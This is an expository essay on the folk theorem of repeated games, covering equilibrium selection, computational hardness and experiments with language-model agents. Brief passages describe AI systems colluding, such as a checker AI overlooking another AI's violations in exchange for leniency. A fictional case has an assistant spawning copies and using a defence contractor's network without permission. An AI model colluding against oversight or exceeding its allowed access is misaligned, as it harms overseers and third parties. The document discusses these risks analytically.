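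Herbert Gintis objected in *The Bounds of Reason* (2009) that rational players have no reason to expect each other to play the same equilibrium unless they share a social norm that coordinates their play, as a choreographer would, and that rationality alone doesn't supply such a norm. In *A Cooperative Species* (2011), Samuel Bowles and Gintis added that many of the folk theorem's equilibria are irrelevant to evolution, because a population would be unlikely to reach them or stay there. Bowles and Gintis explain human cooperation partly by people's willingness to help and punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off.

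The objection that players may not stay at an equilibrium is strongest for large groups and private signals, where many of the known constructions fail after small changes. It is weaker for two players who see each other's actions, because some cooperative strategies then survive both mistakes and evolutionary competition. The point about shared expectations applies in all these cases. Binmore and Gintis both rely on norms to select the equilibrium, so they disagree less about the theorem than about whether people's motives are ultimately self-interested.

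### Fixing the discount factor

Another reply is that the folk theorem describes the limit as δ approaches 1, while real players have a particular δ, at which fewer outcomes may be equilibria. In the donation game, for example, permanent defection is the only equilibrium outcome when δ is below 1/3.

Let M be the largest discounted amount of cooperation that any equilibrium can require of a player from some round onwards. A player who is about to cooperate could instead defect from now on and still receive whatever the other player gives in this round. The total cost of the player's cooperation therefore can't exceed the benefit of the other's cooperation from the next round onwards, which is worth at most 3δM today. So M ≤ 3δM, and if δ is below 1/3, M must be 0.

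The set of equilibria can expand suddenly as the discount factor δ rises. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which constant defection is the only equilibrium for δ below 1/2, but many others appear at exactly 1/2.

In the donation game, the jump is as large as possible. At δ = 1/3, the one-round penance is already an equilibrium strategy. If the players begin with player 1 doing penance, player 1 averages 0 and player 2 averages 8/3. They can also begin with player 2's penance, with cooperation, or with permanent defection. The payoffs from these four options are the corners of the individually rational region, so the players can reach every point in it by tossing a public coin to choose between them. The same is true at every higher δ if they can toss coins in later rounds too.

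For example, the lopsided payoffs of 2.6 and 0.2 require a δ of 5/6 if the players follow the same rule in every round. At δ = 0.4, the players can get the same payoffs if player 2 cooperates alone in the first round and both cooperate from then on.

In this game, then, knowing δ either lets us predict defection or adds nothing to the folk theorem. Blackwell equilibrium, which requires strategies to remain an equilibrium at every high δ, doesn't narrow the set of equilibrium payoffs either when players see every action. The reply is more useful in other settings. With the good-or-bad public signal, for example, players who don't randomise individually can't get more than 1 each in a symmetric equilibrium, however patient they are.

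### Small doubts about the other player

In the early 1980s, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that players may cooperate in a long game with a known last round if each thinks there is a small chance that the other isn't an ordinary payoff-maximiser. The models of this kind that economists had studied by 1986 had far fewer equilibria than infinitely repeated games, which suggested that realistic doubts about other players might solve the problem of too many equilibria.

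Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the answer depends on which doubts the modeller chooses. In their version, each player is "sane" with probability close to 1 and otherwise "crazy", and the players add up their payoffs over a finite number of rounds without discounting. A crazy player follows the target pattern until another player deviates, then switches permanently to the one-shot equilibrium.

In the donation game, suppose there is a 1% chance that each player is committed to grim trigger. A sane player who defects with n rounds left gets at most 3 in total, because both players defect from then on. If the sane player follows grim trigger instead, the total is 2n against a committed opponent and at worst -1 against a sane one. Following grim trigger is therefore better if

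0.01 × 2n - 0.99 ≥ 3,

which holds when at least 200 rounds are left. In a game of 10,000 rounds, sane players cooperate in the first 9,801 and average at least 1.96, even though everyone knows when the game will end.

Suppose the 1% are committed to the lopsided arrangement instead. By the same calculation, sane players will keep to it until about 2,000 rounds are left, so in a long enough game their average payoffs are close to 2.6 and 0.2. If the 1% always defect, permanent defection is an equilibrium.

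A second theorem in the same paper covers payoffs below the one-shot equilibrium, such as the average of -1.5 in the donation game with harm. For most of the game, the players use the same temporary joint punishments as in the infinite version. In a transitional phase near the end, they finish any punishment already under way but don't start new ones. In the last phase, a crazy player minmaxes an opponent who deviated during the transition, unless the crazy player had deviated too. The last two phases have a fixed length, so they hardly affect the average payoff in a long game.

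A modeller who varies the form of irrationality while keeping it very unlikely can obtain essentially every outcome the infinite-horizon theorem allows. Fudenberg and Maskin accept that the approach may still be useful to someone willing to judge which forms of irrationality are plausible. But that judgement has to come from evidence about people, because the theorem doesn't supply it.

### Whether players can find an equilibrium

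Players also have to work out what to do. This is easy in the donation game, but in a game with thousands of possible actions, calculating an equilibrium may be impossible in practice, even though the folk theorem guarantees that many exist.

Repetition makes it easier to compute an equilibrium for two players. Littman and Stone's *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (2005) turns the folk theorem into an algorithm for players who care about their long-run average payoff. It runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the size of the game. As Andersen and Conitzer summarise it, the algorithm calculates how severely each player can punish the other, then finds a mixture of outcomes that gives both players more than their punishment payoffs. Researchers know of no polynomial-time method for one-shot games, even with two players.

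This doesn't remove the problem of multiplicity, because the players still have to choose the same mixture. If one player's program is designed for equal cooperation and the other's for the lopsided arrangement, each may treat the other's normal play as a deviation and start to punish it.

*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) showed that the advantage of repetition disappears with three or more players, when even the minmax payoff is hard to calculate. In the proof, players 1 and 2 each choose a point in a network and one of three colours for it. Player 3 wins by guessing either point, or if the two choices conflict, for example by giving connected points the same colour. If a valid colouring of the network's n points exists, players 1 and 2 can hold player 3 to a payoff of 1/n. Otherwise player 3 can get slightly more. Calculating the minmax payoff accurately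 would therefore show whether a valid colouring exists, which is an NP-hard problem. A fast solution to it would give fast solutions to all problems whose answers are easy to check.

Players might find some equilibrium without knowing their minmax payoffs, so Borgs and colleagues also prove that finding any equilibrium is hard. They take any one-shot game and add a player called the kibitzer, who picks one of the others and suggests a different action. If that action would have been better, the chosen player pays the kibitzer the difference. If it would have been worse, the kibitzer pays. All payoffs sum to zero and everyone can guarantee themselves at least 0, so the kibitzer can't make a profit in equilibrium. The other players must therefore play an equilibrium of the original game in every round. This means that solving repeated games with three players is at least as hard as solving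 one-shot games with two.

Finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game belongs to PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. A typical example is finding the end of a path that may be exponentially long, given its start and a rule for taking the next step. Borgs and colleagues assume that no randomised algorithm can solve all PPAD problems in polynomial time. Their result also covers approximate equilibria, provided that the permitted error and 1 - δ don't shrink too fast as the game grows.

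The hardness of minmax payoffs depends on the unproven assumption that some problems with easily checked answers are hard to solve. Results in complexity theory in 2026 did not refute it. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long it takes to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. The new algorithms take less than exponential time but still far more than polynomial time. In late November, The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described P vs NP, the question of whether the assumption about easily checked answers is true, as unsolved.

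A stronger assumption is that PPAD problems take nearly exponential time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the refutations don't directly contradict even this assumption, because its original wording already allows for savings of that size. The result of Borgs and colleagues needs a much weaker assumption. Other support comes from cryptography. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, list many cryptographic assumptions that would make PPAD problems hard, including one about lattices that Choudhuri used in a 2026 proof.

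Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof of Borgs and colleagues but dispute what it implies. They argue that if we care about computation because real players have limited computing power, then potential deviators do too. They also assume that players can remember the results of earlier calculations and that secure public-key encryption exists. Under these assumptions, an algorithm can find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time for any fixed number of players.

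The players start by repeating an agreed sequence of actions. If someone deviates, the others use their moves in the game to send each other encrypted messages and agree on a secret random number. They use this number to coordinate punishments that look random to the deviator. This method avoids the difficulty with minmax payoffs because coordinated punishments are much easier to calculate than independent ones.

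To make the threats credible, Halpern and colleagues limit the length of the punishment, as Fudenberg and Maskin did. They also have the players change their encryption keys regularly. For any key there is some program that happens to contain the secret, so a deviator who switched to that program could predict the punishments until the key changed.

Both sides of this debate assume that some problems are hard to solve. If every problem with easily checked answers were easy to solve, public-key encryption would be insecure, but players could compute equilibria directly. Finding approximate equilibria can therefore be too hard for players with limited computing power only if some of these problems are hard to solve but secure public-key encryption doesn't exist.

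### Which equilibrium people choose

The folk theorem gives people in experiments no way to choose between equilibria. In the donation game, cooperation is possible from δ = 1/3, but at that value grim trigger is worth playing only if a player is certain that the other will use it too, because it loses 1 in the first round against someone who always defects.

Suppose the opponent plays grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Grim trigger then averages 2p - (1 - p)(1 - δ), and permanent defection averages 3p(1 - δ). Grim trigger is at least as good when

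p ≥ (1 - δ)/(2δ).

| δ | Lowest probability of grim trigger that makes it worth playing |
| --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

If the opponent is equally likely to play grim trigger or permanent defection, grim trigger is the better choice only when δ is above 1/2. Game theorists then say that grim trigger risk-dominates permanent defection. When δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player with no idea which of the two strategies to expect should defect.

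In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette (2018) pooled results from many experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They found that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium, as the theory implies. But cooperation rates are high only when cooperating remains worthwhile despite considerable doubt about what the other player will do. Permanent defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for most behaviour when players see each other's actions.

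The 78% cooperation rate in Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's error-free games fits this pattern, because grim trigger was worth playing in those games if at least one opponent in 21 used it.

This regularity is an empirical answer to the problem of multiplicity, at least for the choice between cooperating and defecting. It is less informative about unequal arrangements, because the calculation compares only two strategies and equal cooperation is an obvious target in a symmetric game.

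Whether grim trigger is the better choice against an opponent equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect also depends on how much a lone cooperator loses, which plays no part in the folk theorem. If that loss were 3 instead of 1, grim trigger would still be an equilibrium from δ = 1/3, but it would be the better choice against such an opponent only from δ = 2/3.

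## Which assumptions hold for long-lived AI systems

The folk theorems apply to any players who meet their assumptions, whether people, firms or software. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that many game theorists usually explain cooperation by repetition, but they consider repetition a brittle basis for cooperation among AI agents. Some important games happen only once (their example is nuclear war). Even when a game does repeat, the agents may choose incompatible equilibria, or conditions may fall just short of what cooperation needs.

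### Who the lasting player is

Punishment deters only a player who expects to suffer from it later. With an AI agent, it is unclear whether that player is a single running copy (an instance), the model behind it, the company that provides the model, or the person or firm that owns the agent. An instance may exist for only one task. A model lasts until its developer replaces it, and in the meantime it may act for people on both sides of the same deal. Companies and owners usually last longer.

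Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, point out that an agent may have no unique future continuation, because people can copy and branch it. If it doesn't care about its continuations' reputation, repetition gives it less reason to cooperate. But a little concern can be enough. Suppose a new continuation takes over after every round of the donation game, and the agent gives its continuations' payoffs a weight w relative to its own. Under grim trigger, defecting gains the agent 1 and costs its continuations 2 in every later round, so it will cooperate if

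2wδ/(1 - δ) ≥ 1.

At δ = 0.9, w has to be only about 6%. An agent with a w of zero always defects.

Memory resets can undermine cooperation because an agent can't punish a defection it has forgotten. Designers may erase an agent's memory to protect privacy, for example. Cooperation may still be possible if the owner keeps a log that the agent can read, or if the agent uses a strategy that depends only on the last round. However, *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that expanded recall erodes cooperative intent in agents built on large language models.

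*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a fictional example to show how this confusion about identity affects the law. A user asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and works with agents from other companies, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody can identify the one that approved the connection, so a penalty could fall on the wrong agent and fail to deter the one responsible.

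Courts could instead trace each action to a human owner and punish the owner. Arbel and colleagues argue that this is necessary but not sufficient, because owners can't fully control what their agents do. They therefore propose the A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It would hold money and computing power, and each of its official acts would require its digital certificate. A fine would then leave its AI managers with fewer resources for their goals, whichever copies were running.

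The A-corp would be the kind of lasting player that repeated games require. But this depends on a prediction that its managers would share control only with agents that have the same goals, and that badly run A-corps would go out of business. Until something like an A-corp exists, an agent's owner is usually the better candidate for the lasting player, at least where the owner bears the losses the agent causes and can replace it.

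### Whether fast interaction makes agents patient

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that people can easily create and destroy agents, so others may have little reason to trust the agents. A cheater could return under a new name, as with online pseudonyms. Unique identifiers for agents would make reputations possible. Cooperation is also at risk if a developer announces when it will retire a model and the next model doesn't inherit its relationships, because the game then has a known end date and backward induction applies.

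Speed might make up for this. AI agents can interact many times a day, so hardly any interest accrues between rounds. At an interest rate of 5% a year, even one round per day gives a δ of about 0.9999. On this view, agents that interact often are patient enough to cooperate.

Playing rounds faster reduces the discounting due to interest between rounds, but the discount factor δ also depends on the chance that the relationship ends after each round. If a relationship lasts a day on average, moving from one round an hour to one a minute raises δ from about 0.96 to 0.999. If it lasts for one task of 20 rounds on average, δ is about 0.95 at any speed.

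Detection matters too. Suppose a defector in the donation game gets 3 per round until the other player notices after T rounds, and 0 from then on. Cooperation then requires

2 ≥ 3(1 - δᵀ), that is, δᵀ ≥ 1/3.

If owners check their agents' logs once a month, faster play brings the per-round discount factor δ closer to 1 but also increases T, the number of rounds before a defection is detected, so δᵀ stays the same. Faster play supports cooperation only if detection also speeds up. With noisy signals, acting more often can make cooperation impossible.

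Permanent defection is still an equilibrium when the discount factor δ is very close to 1, so even a very patient agent may not cooperate. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) found that most LLMs cooperated more in a repeated donation game when δ was 0.99 than when it was 0.1 or 0.5. This suggests that the models respond to the δ they are given, but it isn't evidence that fast interaction makes them care about the future.

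Speed also leaves people less time to intervene when something goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues cite the flash crash of 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Fast trading algorithms contributed to the crash, although later studies concluded that they did not cause it.

Cooperation can also disappear suddenly when conditions get slightly worse. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which players hear about defections through a social network. As the model's parameters changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation went abruptly from everyone to no one.

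### Goals, responses and expectations

Repeated-game models usually assume that payoffs stay the same, but an AI agent's goals may change because they depend on training, developer and user instructions, and whatever the agent has stored in memory. Perrault and Wilder say it is unclear what current models want, and that changing the description of a task or the agent's role can dramatically change its behaviour. In the donation game, an update that doubled an agent's cost of cooperating would raise the threshold for δ from 1/3 to 2/3, and the other player might not know about the update.

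In equilibrium, each player must also respond optimally to the others, and training doesn't guarantee this. For example, Q-learning, a standard method, finds the best policy for a single agent under modest conditions but may never converge when several agents learn at once. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, standard learning algorithms tend to end up in mutual defection in repeated games, even when cooperative equilibria exist. Developers could also train agents to value cooperation for its own sake. Such agents might cooperate without any threat of punishment, so the folk theorem would not explain their cooperation.

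Shared expectations are perhaps the weakest assumption for agents from different developers, because each developer might build in a different equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated a simpler failure with GPT-3.5, an older language model. They trained one version on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Although the two versions had the same goal, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

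A developer can reduce this uncertainty by telling agents which equilibrium to play. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) does this with prompts that describe a particular cooperative equilibrium. This is easy when one company runs all the agents, but competing companies would first have to agree on an equilibrium.

### When a few providers advise many players

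Software can keep detailed records, so an agent's actions may be easier to observe than a person's. Agents might also read each other's code or simulate each other, which could support cooperation without repetition. But monitoring raises privacy problems, and seeing an action does not always reveal who is responsible for it.

Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, study a model where the players are AI providers. Each provider advises a large population of clients, who meet at random and follow its instructions. A provider wants its own clients to do well on average. Clients don't know which provider advises the person they meet, so a provider can't tell them to treat its own clients differently.

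Sharing a provider can produce cooperation even without repetition. Suppose the clients play a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | -2, -2 | -5, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, -5 | -4, -4 |

One provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and the other advises 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, and their average payoff is 0.9 × (-2) + 0.1 × (-5) = -2.3. The small provider's clients mostly meet cooperators, and their average payoff is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (-4) = -0.4. The larger provider does worse for its clients here, but size is an advantage in some other games.

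In the donation game, a provider's share of the population determines whether cooperation benefits its clients as a group. A client who cooperates loses 1 and somebody else gains 3. If the provider advises a share p of the population, the recipient is also its client with probability p, so its clients gain on average when p is above 1/3. With shares of 90% and 10%, only the large provider's clients cooperate, and they average 1.7 while the small provider's clients average 2.7. A provider has this incentive only if it has clients in both roles. If one provider advised only buyers and another only sellers, the one-shot equilibria would be the same as without providers.

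Repetition allows both providers to cooperate. Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem for sufficiently patient providers. Its equilibria are approximate Nash equilibria, in which a provider could gain at most a small amount, ε, by deviating.

In the donation game, the large provider can always secure 1.7 by having its clients cooperate, while the small provider's minmax payoff is 0. Full cooperation gives each provider a payoff of 2, so the theorem covers it. But to punish the small provider, the large one would have to tell its clients to defect even against each other, which would lower their average payoff from 1.7 to 0. A Nash equilibrium does not require this threat to be credible.

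After each round, providers see the actions in their clients' games, but not which provider advised whom. Because the populations are large, they can work out from these actions how often clients in each role took each action. They can therefore tell that somebody deviated, but not who.

The paper illustrates this with three thieves (a planner, a burglar and a driver), each of whom must tell investigators that one of the other two was responsible. If each is named once, all go free and get 0. If two name the third, the third gets -2.1 and the other two get 1 each. Three providers each advise 80% of the clients in one role and 10% in each of the others. The providers agree that planners will name burglars, burglars will name drivers and drivers will name planners. If 1% of burglars name the planner instead, any of the three providers could have told them to.

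To find the culprit, the providers take turns being inspected. The provider under inspection usually follows the agreement, but at secret random times it makes a test move, telling all its clients in each role to take a particular action. Suppose the drivers' main provider is under inspection. It advises 10% of burglars, so alone it can make at most 10% name the planner. If its test move makes all of them name the planner in the same round that another provider secretly switches a further 1%, then 11% of burglars name the planner. The inspected provider can't have caused this alone, so the others clear it and inspect the next one.

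A provider that keeps deviating will eventually be inspected itself. The other providers then count the rounds in which play differed from the agreement. If there are many more of these rounds than the test moves should produce, they punish that provider for a fixed number of rounds.

This method leaves some room for cheating. The number of test moves varies by chance, so the others must tolerate a few extra deviations. If test moves should occur in 1% of rounds, for example, the strategy in the proof allows deviations in up to 3%. A provider under inspection can profit from that allowance, and one that isn't under inspection can gain a little before its turn. These gains can be made as small as desired but not eliminated, so the equilibrium is only approximate.

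Shaki and colleagues present the model as describing a possible future, not current AI services. The model assumes that clients follow instructions and that the game stays the same. It also leaves out clients who switch providers, although clients might leave a provider whose advice served the group at their expense.

### Testing before punishing

When players randomize, a deviation can be hard to detect even if there is no doubt about who took each action. If an unequal arrangement requires player 2 always to cooperate and player 1 to cooperate 40% of the time, and player 1 decides by a private random draw instead of a public coin toss, player 2 can't tell from a single defection whether player 1 is cheating.

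*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) describes a strategy in which players cooperate until a statistical test finds enough evidence of cheating, then switch permanently to an equilibrium of the stage game.

One version of the test keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each round, player 2 estimates from player 1's earlier actions how likely the latest action was, divides this by the agreed probability, and multiplies the score by the result. (The estimates start at one half and then follow the observed frequencies.) If player 1 always defects, the score after n rounds is

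(5/3)ⁿ/(n + 1).

If player 2 punishes when the score reaches 20, an honest player 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever being punished. A player 1 who always defects reaches 20 after 11 rounds, getting 3 per round until then and 0 afterwards. Honest play gets about 2.6 per round, so it is better than always defecting if δ is at least about 0.83. If player 1 cooperates 30% of the time instead of 40%, detection takes around 260 rounds, but the gain is only 0.1 per round. Small deviations like this are one reason the result is again an approximate equilibrium.

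A player can exploit the running score by building up a good record before cheating. After 1,000 honest rounds, player 1 could defect about 150 times in a row before the score reached 20. Capitaine and colleagues therefore guarantee this version only against players who cheat at a constant rate from the start.

Their other version divides the game into blocks and tests each block separately, so a good record in earlier blocks doesn't protect a player who cheats later. It works against every kind of deviation, and its threats are approximately credible except after unlikely histories. But each new block adds another chance of a false alarm, so honest players will eventually punish each other. Longer blocks make false alarms rarer but give cheaters more time before they are caught. In both versions, players must be patient enough for punishment to deter them despite the whole delay before detection,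 as in the example of monthly log checks.

### Cooperation at other people's expense

Making these assumptions hold for AI agents would not always be desirable. The folk theorems count only the players' payoffs. Suppose that each time someone cooperates in the donation game, an outsider loses 5. Under mutual cooperation, the two players gain 4 in total and outsiders lose 10, but grim trigger still sustains cooperation whenever δ is at least 1/3. The three thieves are another example, since they cooperate to keep all three from being convicted.

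Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Price-fixing is the standard example. Some AI safety methods also rely on AI systems not cooperating, such as having one system check another's work or argue against it. If the same two systems meet repeatedly, the checker might overlook violations in return for similar treatment later.

Measures that support useful cooperation can also support collusion. Identifiers and shared records would help buyers avoid a dishonest seller, but they would also help colluding sellers find out which of them had cut its price.

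## How trained AI agents play repeated games

Lack of memory is part of the reason standard learning algorithms tend to end up in mutual defection. Garrido-Merchán points out that an agent that ignores the past can sustain only mutual defection, while one bit of memory is enough to play grim trigger or tit-for-tat.

But an agent with a memory may never learn to use it this way. Suppose two learners in the donation game can see the last round but begin by choosing at random. Neither responds yet to what the other did, so cooperating lowers a learner's payoff by 1 in that round and has no effect on its later payoffs. Each then learns to defect before the other has learned to reciprocate.

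In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues designed agents that anticipate how their behaviour will change what the opponent learns. Such an agent can benefit from rewarding cooperation, because this teaches the opponent to cooperate more. Two of these agents learned to play something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proof that Q-learners, which are simpler and lack this foresight, can also learn to cooperate in the same game when trained against themselves.

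Many recent experiments use large language models instead, which can play a game from a written description without practising it first.

### Six language models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own points and matched every model with every other, and with itself, in four games:

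- **Prisoner's dilemma:** a donation game in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, with 1 point added to every payoff.
- **Public goods game:** three players each keep 1 point or put it in a common pot, which grows by half and is then split equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets the lower price minus 2.
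- **Trust game:** one player decides whether to invest more money with a partner, who decides whether to share the returns.

The models played each game once with no mechanism to support cooperation, then under several such mechanisms. Repetition represented a 0.8 probability that the same players would meet again after each round, and players saw the last three rounds. To avoid noise from random endings, the researchers ran 15 rounds every time and gave later rounds less weight. Under reputation, partners changed every round, but players could see their new partner's recent actions. A fuller record also showed the earlier actions of the partner's past opponents.

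Mediators and contracts can support cooperation without repetition. A mediator acts for any player who delegates to it. In the donation game, it could cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. A contract attaches payments to actions. If every defector had to pay the other player 2, cooperation would become the dominant action in the donation game. The models themselves designed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

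The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated selection, in which models with higher payoffs gradually replaced those with lower ones.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | All four | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
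| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but poorly in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round.

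In one-shot games, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often. But in repeated games, the models that came to dominate the population cooperated almost fully with one another. This calculation only changes the mix of six existing models, so it doesn't test whether a model trained to exploit the survivors could do better. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work.

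### Why the theory does not explain the differences

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome under repetition, the fuller reputation record, mediators and contracts. Under repetition and the reputation record, this requires players to be patient enough and see the whole history. If they see only a few rounds, as in the experiment, the proof guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under every mechanism.

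Because each of these mechanisms has multiple equilibria, the theory gives no reason to expect more cooperation under one than another. Yet the average scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.80.

The reputation results are especially awkward because the models cooperated less when they had the fuller record, which let them recognise justified punishments. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record yet.

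In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers also varied the continuation probability δ. Under repetition, the average payoff was 1.86 at δ = 0.7, 1.77 at 0.8 and 1.84 at 0.9, where full cooperation gives 2 and mutual defection gives 1. The lack of a steady rise with δ is consistent with the folk theorem, because grim trigger requires a δ of at least 1/2 in this game, so cooperation is an equilibrium at all three values.

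But the risk of cooperating changes with δ. Against an opponent who might always defect, grim trigger is worth playing at δ = 0.7 only if there is at least a 43% chance that the opponent is playing it too. At δ = 0.9, an 11% chance is enough. People cooperate more when cooperation is worthwhile even if the opponent is less likely to cooperate, but these models' behavior hardly changed. With the simple reputation record, their average even fell, from 1.54 at δ = 0.7 to 1.32 at δ = 0.9.

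### Whether models respond to the horizon

A stricter test would include values of δ at which cooperation is not an equilibrium. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) ran such a test in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. They used the design of an earlier human experiment to test GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Mutual cooperation paid each player 65, mutual defection paid 35, and defecting against a cooperator paid 100, so players can sustain constant cooperation in equilibrium only if δ is at least 7/13, or about 0.54.

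| What players knew | Cooperation by people | Cooperation by models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| δ = 0 | 9% | 33% |
| δ = 0.5 | 27% | 38% |
| δ = 0.75 | 38% | 38% |
| Exactly 1 round | 10% | 16% |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10% | 21% |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21% | 24% |

Like people, the models cooperated more when they did not know when the game would end. But raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75, which makes cooperation an equilibrium, increased cooperation among people and not, on average, among the models. Individual models differed widely. At δ = 0.75, Claude 3.5 cooperated 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 less than 1%.

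Most models in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* did respond to δ, but the study varied it from 0.1 to 0.99, a much wider range than in CoopEval. Its players never met the same partner twice and relied on public gossip to learn about one another. Reasoning models were more sensitive to incentives than chat models, which sometimes cooperated when it wasn't in their interest. Without gossip, for instance, defection was the only equilibrium, but GPT-4o Mini still cooperated 36% of the time.

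Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments against strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. They told the models that each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round. Google's Gemini models adapted to the conditions, while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative and, in one tournament, died out as higher-scoring players multiplied. When the models explained their moves, they often mentioned how long the match was likely to last. However, the most advanced models in the study were small ones such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers ran each main tournament only once.

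The clearest differences between models appear when they know which round is the last. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including in social dilemmas of exactly ten rounds, and found three patterns:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | at least 99% | 57% |
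| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 3% | below 3% |

Only GPT-5 Nano plays roughly as backward induction requires. Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour to game-theoretic models in which self-interested players build a reputation for cooperating and exploit it at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates in the last round more often than not, although this can only lower its payoff. It may value cooperation for its own sake or simply not apply backward induction, and Affonso's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

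A model's behaviour is also a poor predictor of its successor's. Across generations of OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. Developers have since released newer models, whose behaviour could differ just as much.

Researchers can also misjudge a model by assuming it has information about the horizon that its prompt left out. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports average cooperation rates of 89% to 95% in a 15-round prisoner's dilemma. An earlier version compared this behaviour with backward induction. The revised version withdraws the comparison because the prompts never stated the number of rounds.

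### Cooperation as a default

High cooperation rates don't necessarily mean that models understand the incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a group game in which the value of cooperating can fall to zero. Each of six players starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability.

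When this probability is below 1/2, reaching the target is not an equilibrium. When it is zero, contributing only lowers a player's payoff. Yet when six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about as much at zero probability as at any other level.

The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt saying that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions out of 40, where an equal share of the target is 20.

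| Model | No risk, goal not stated | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

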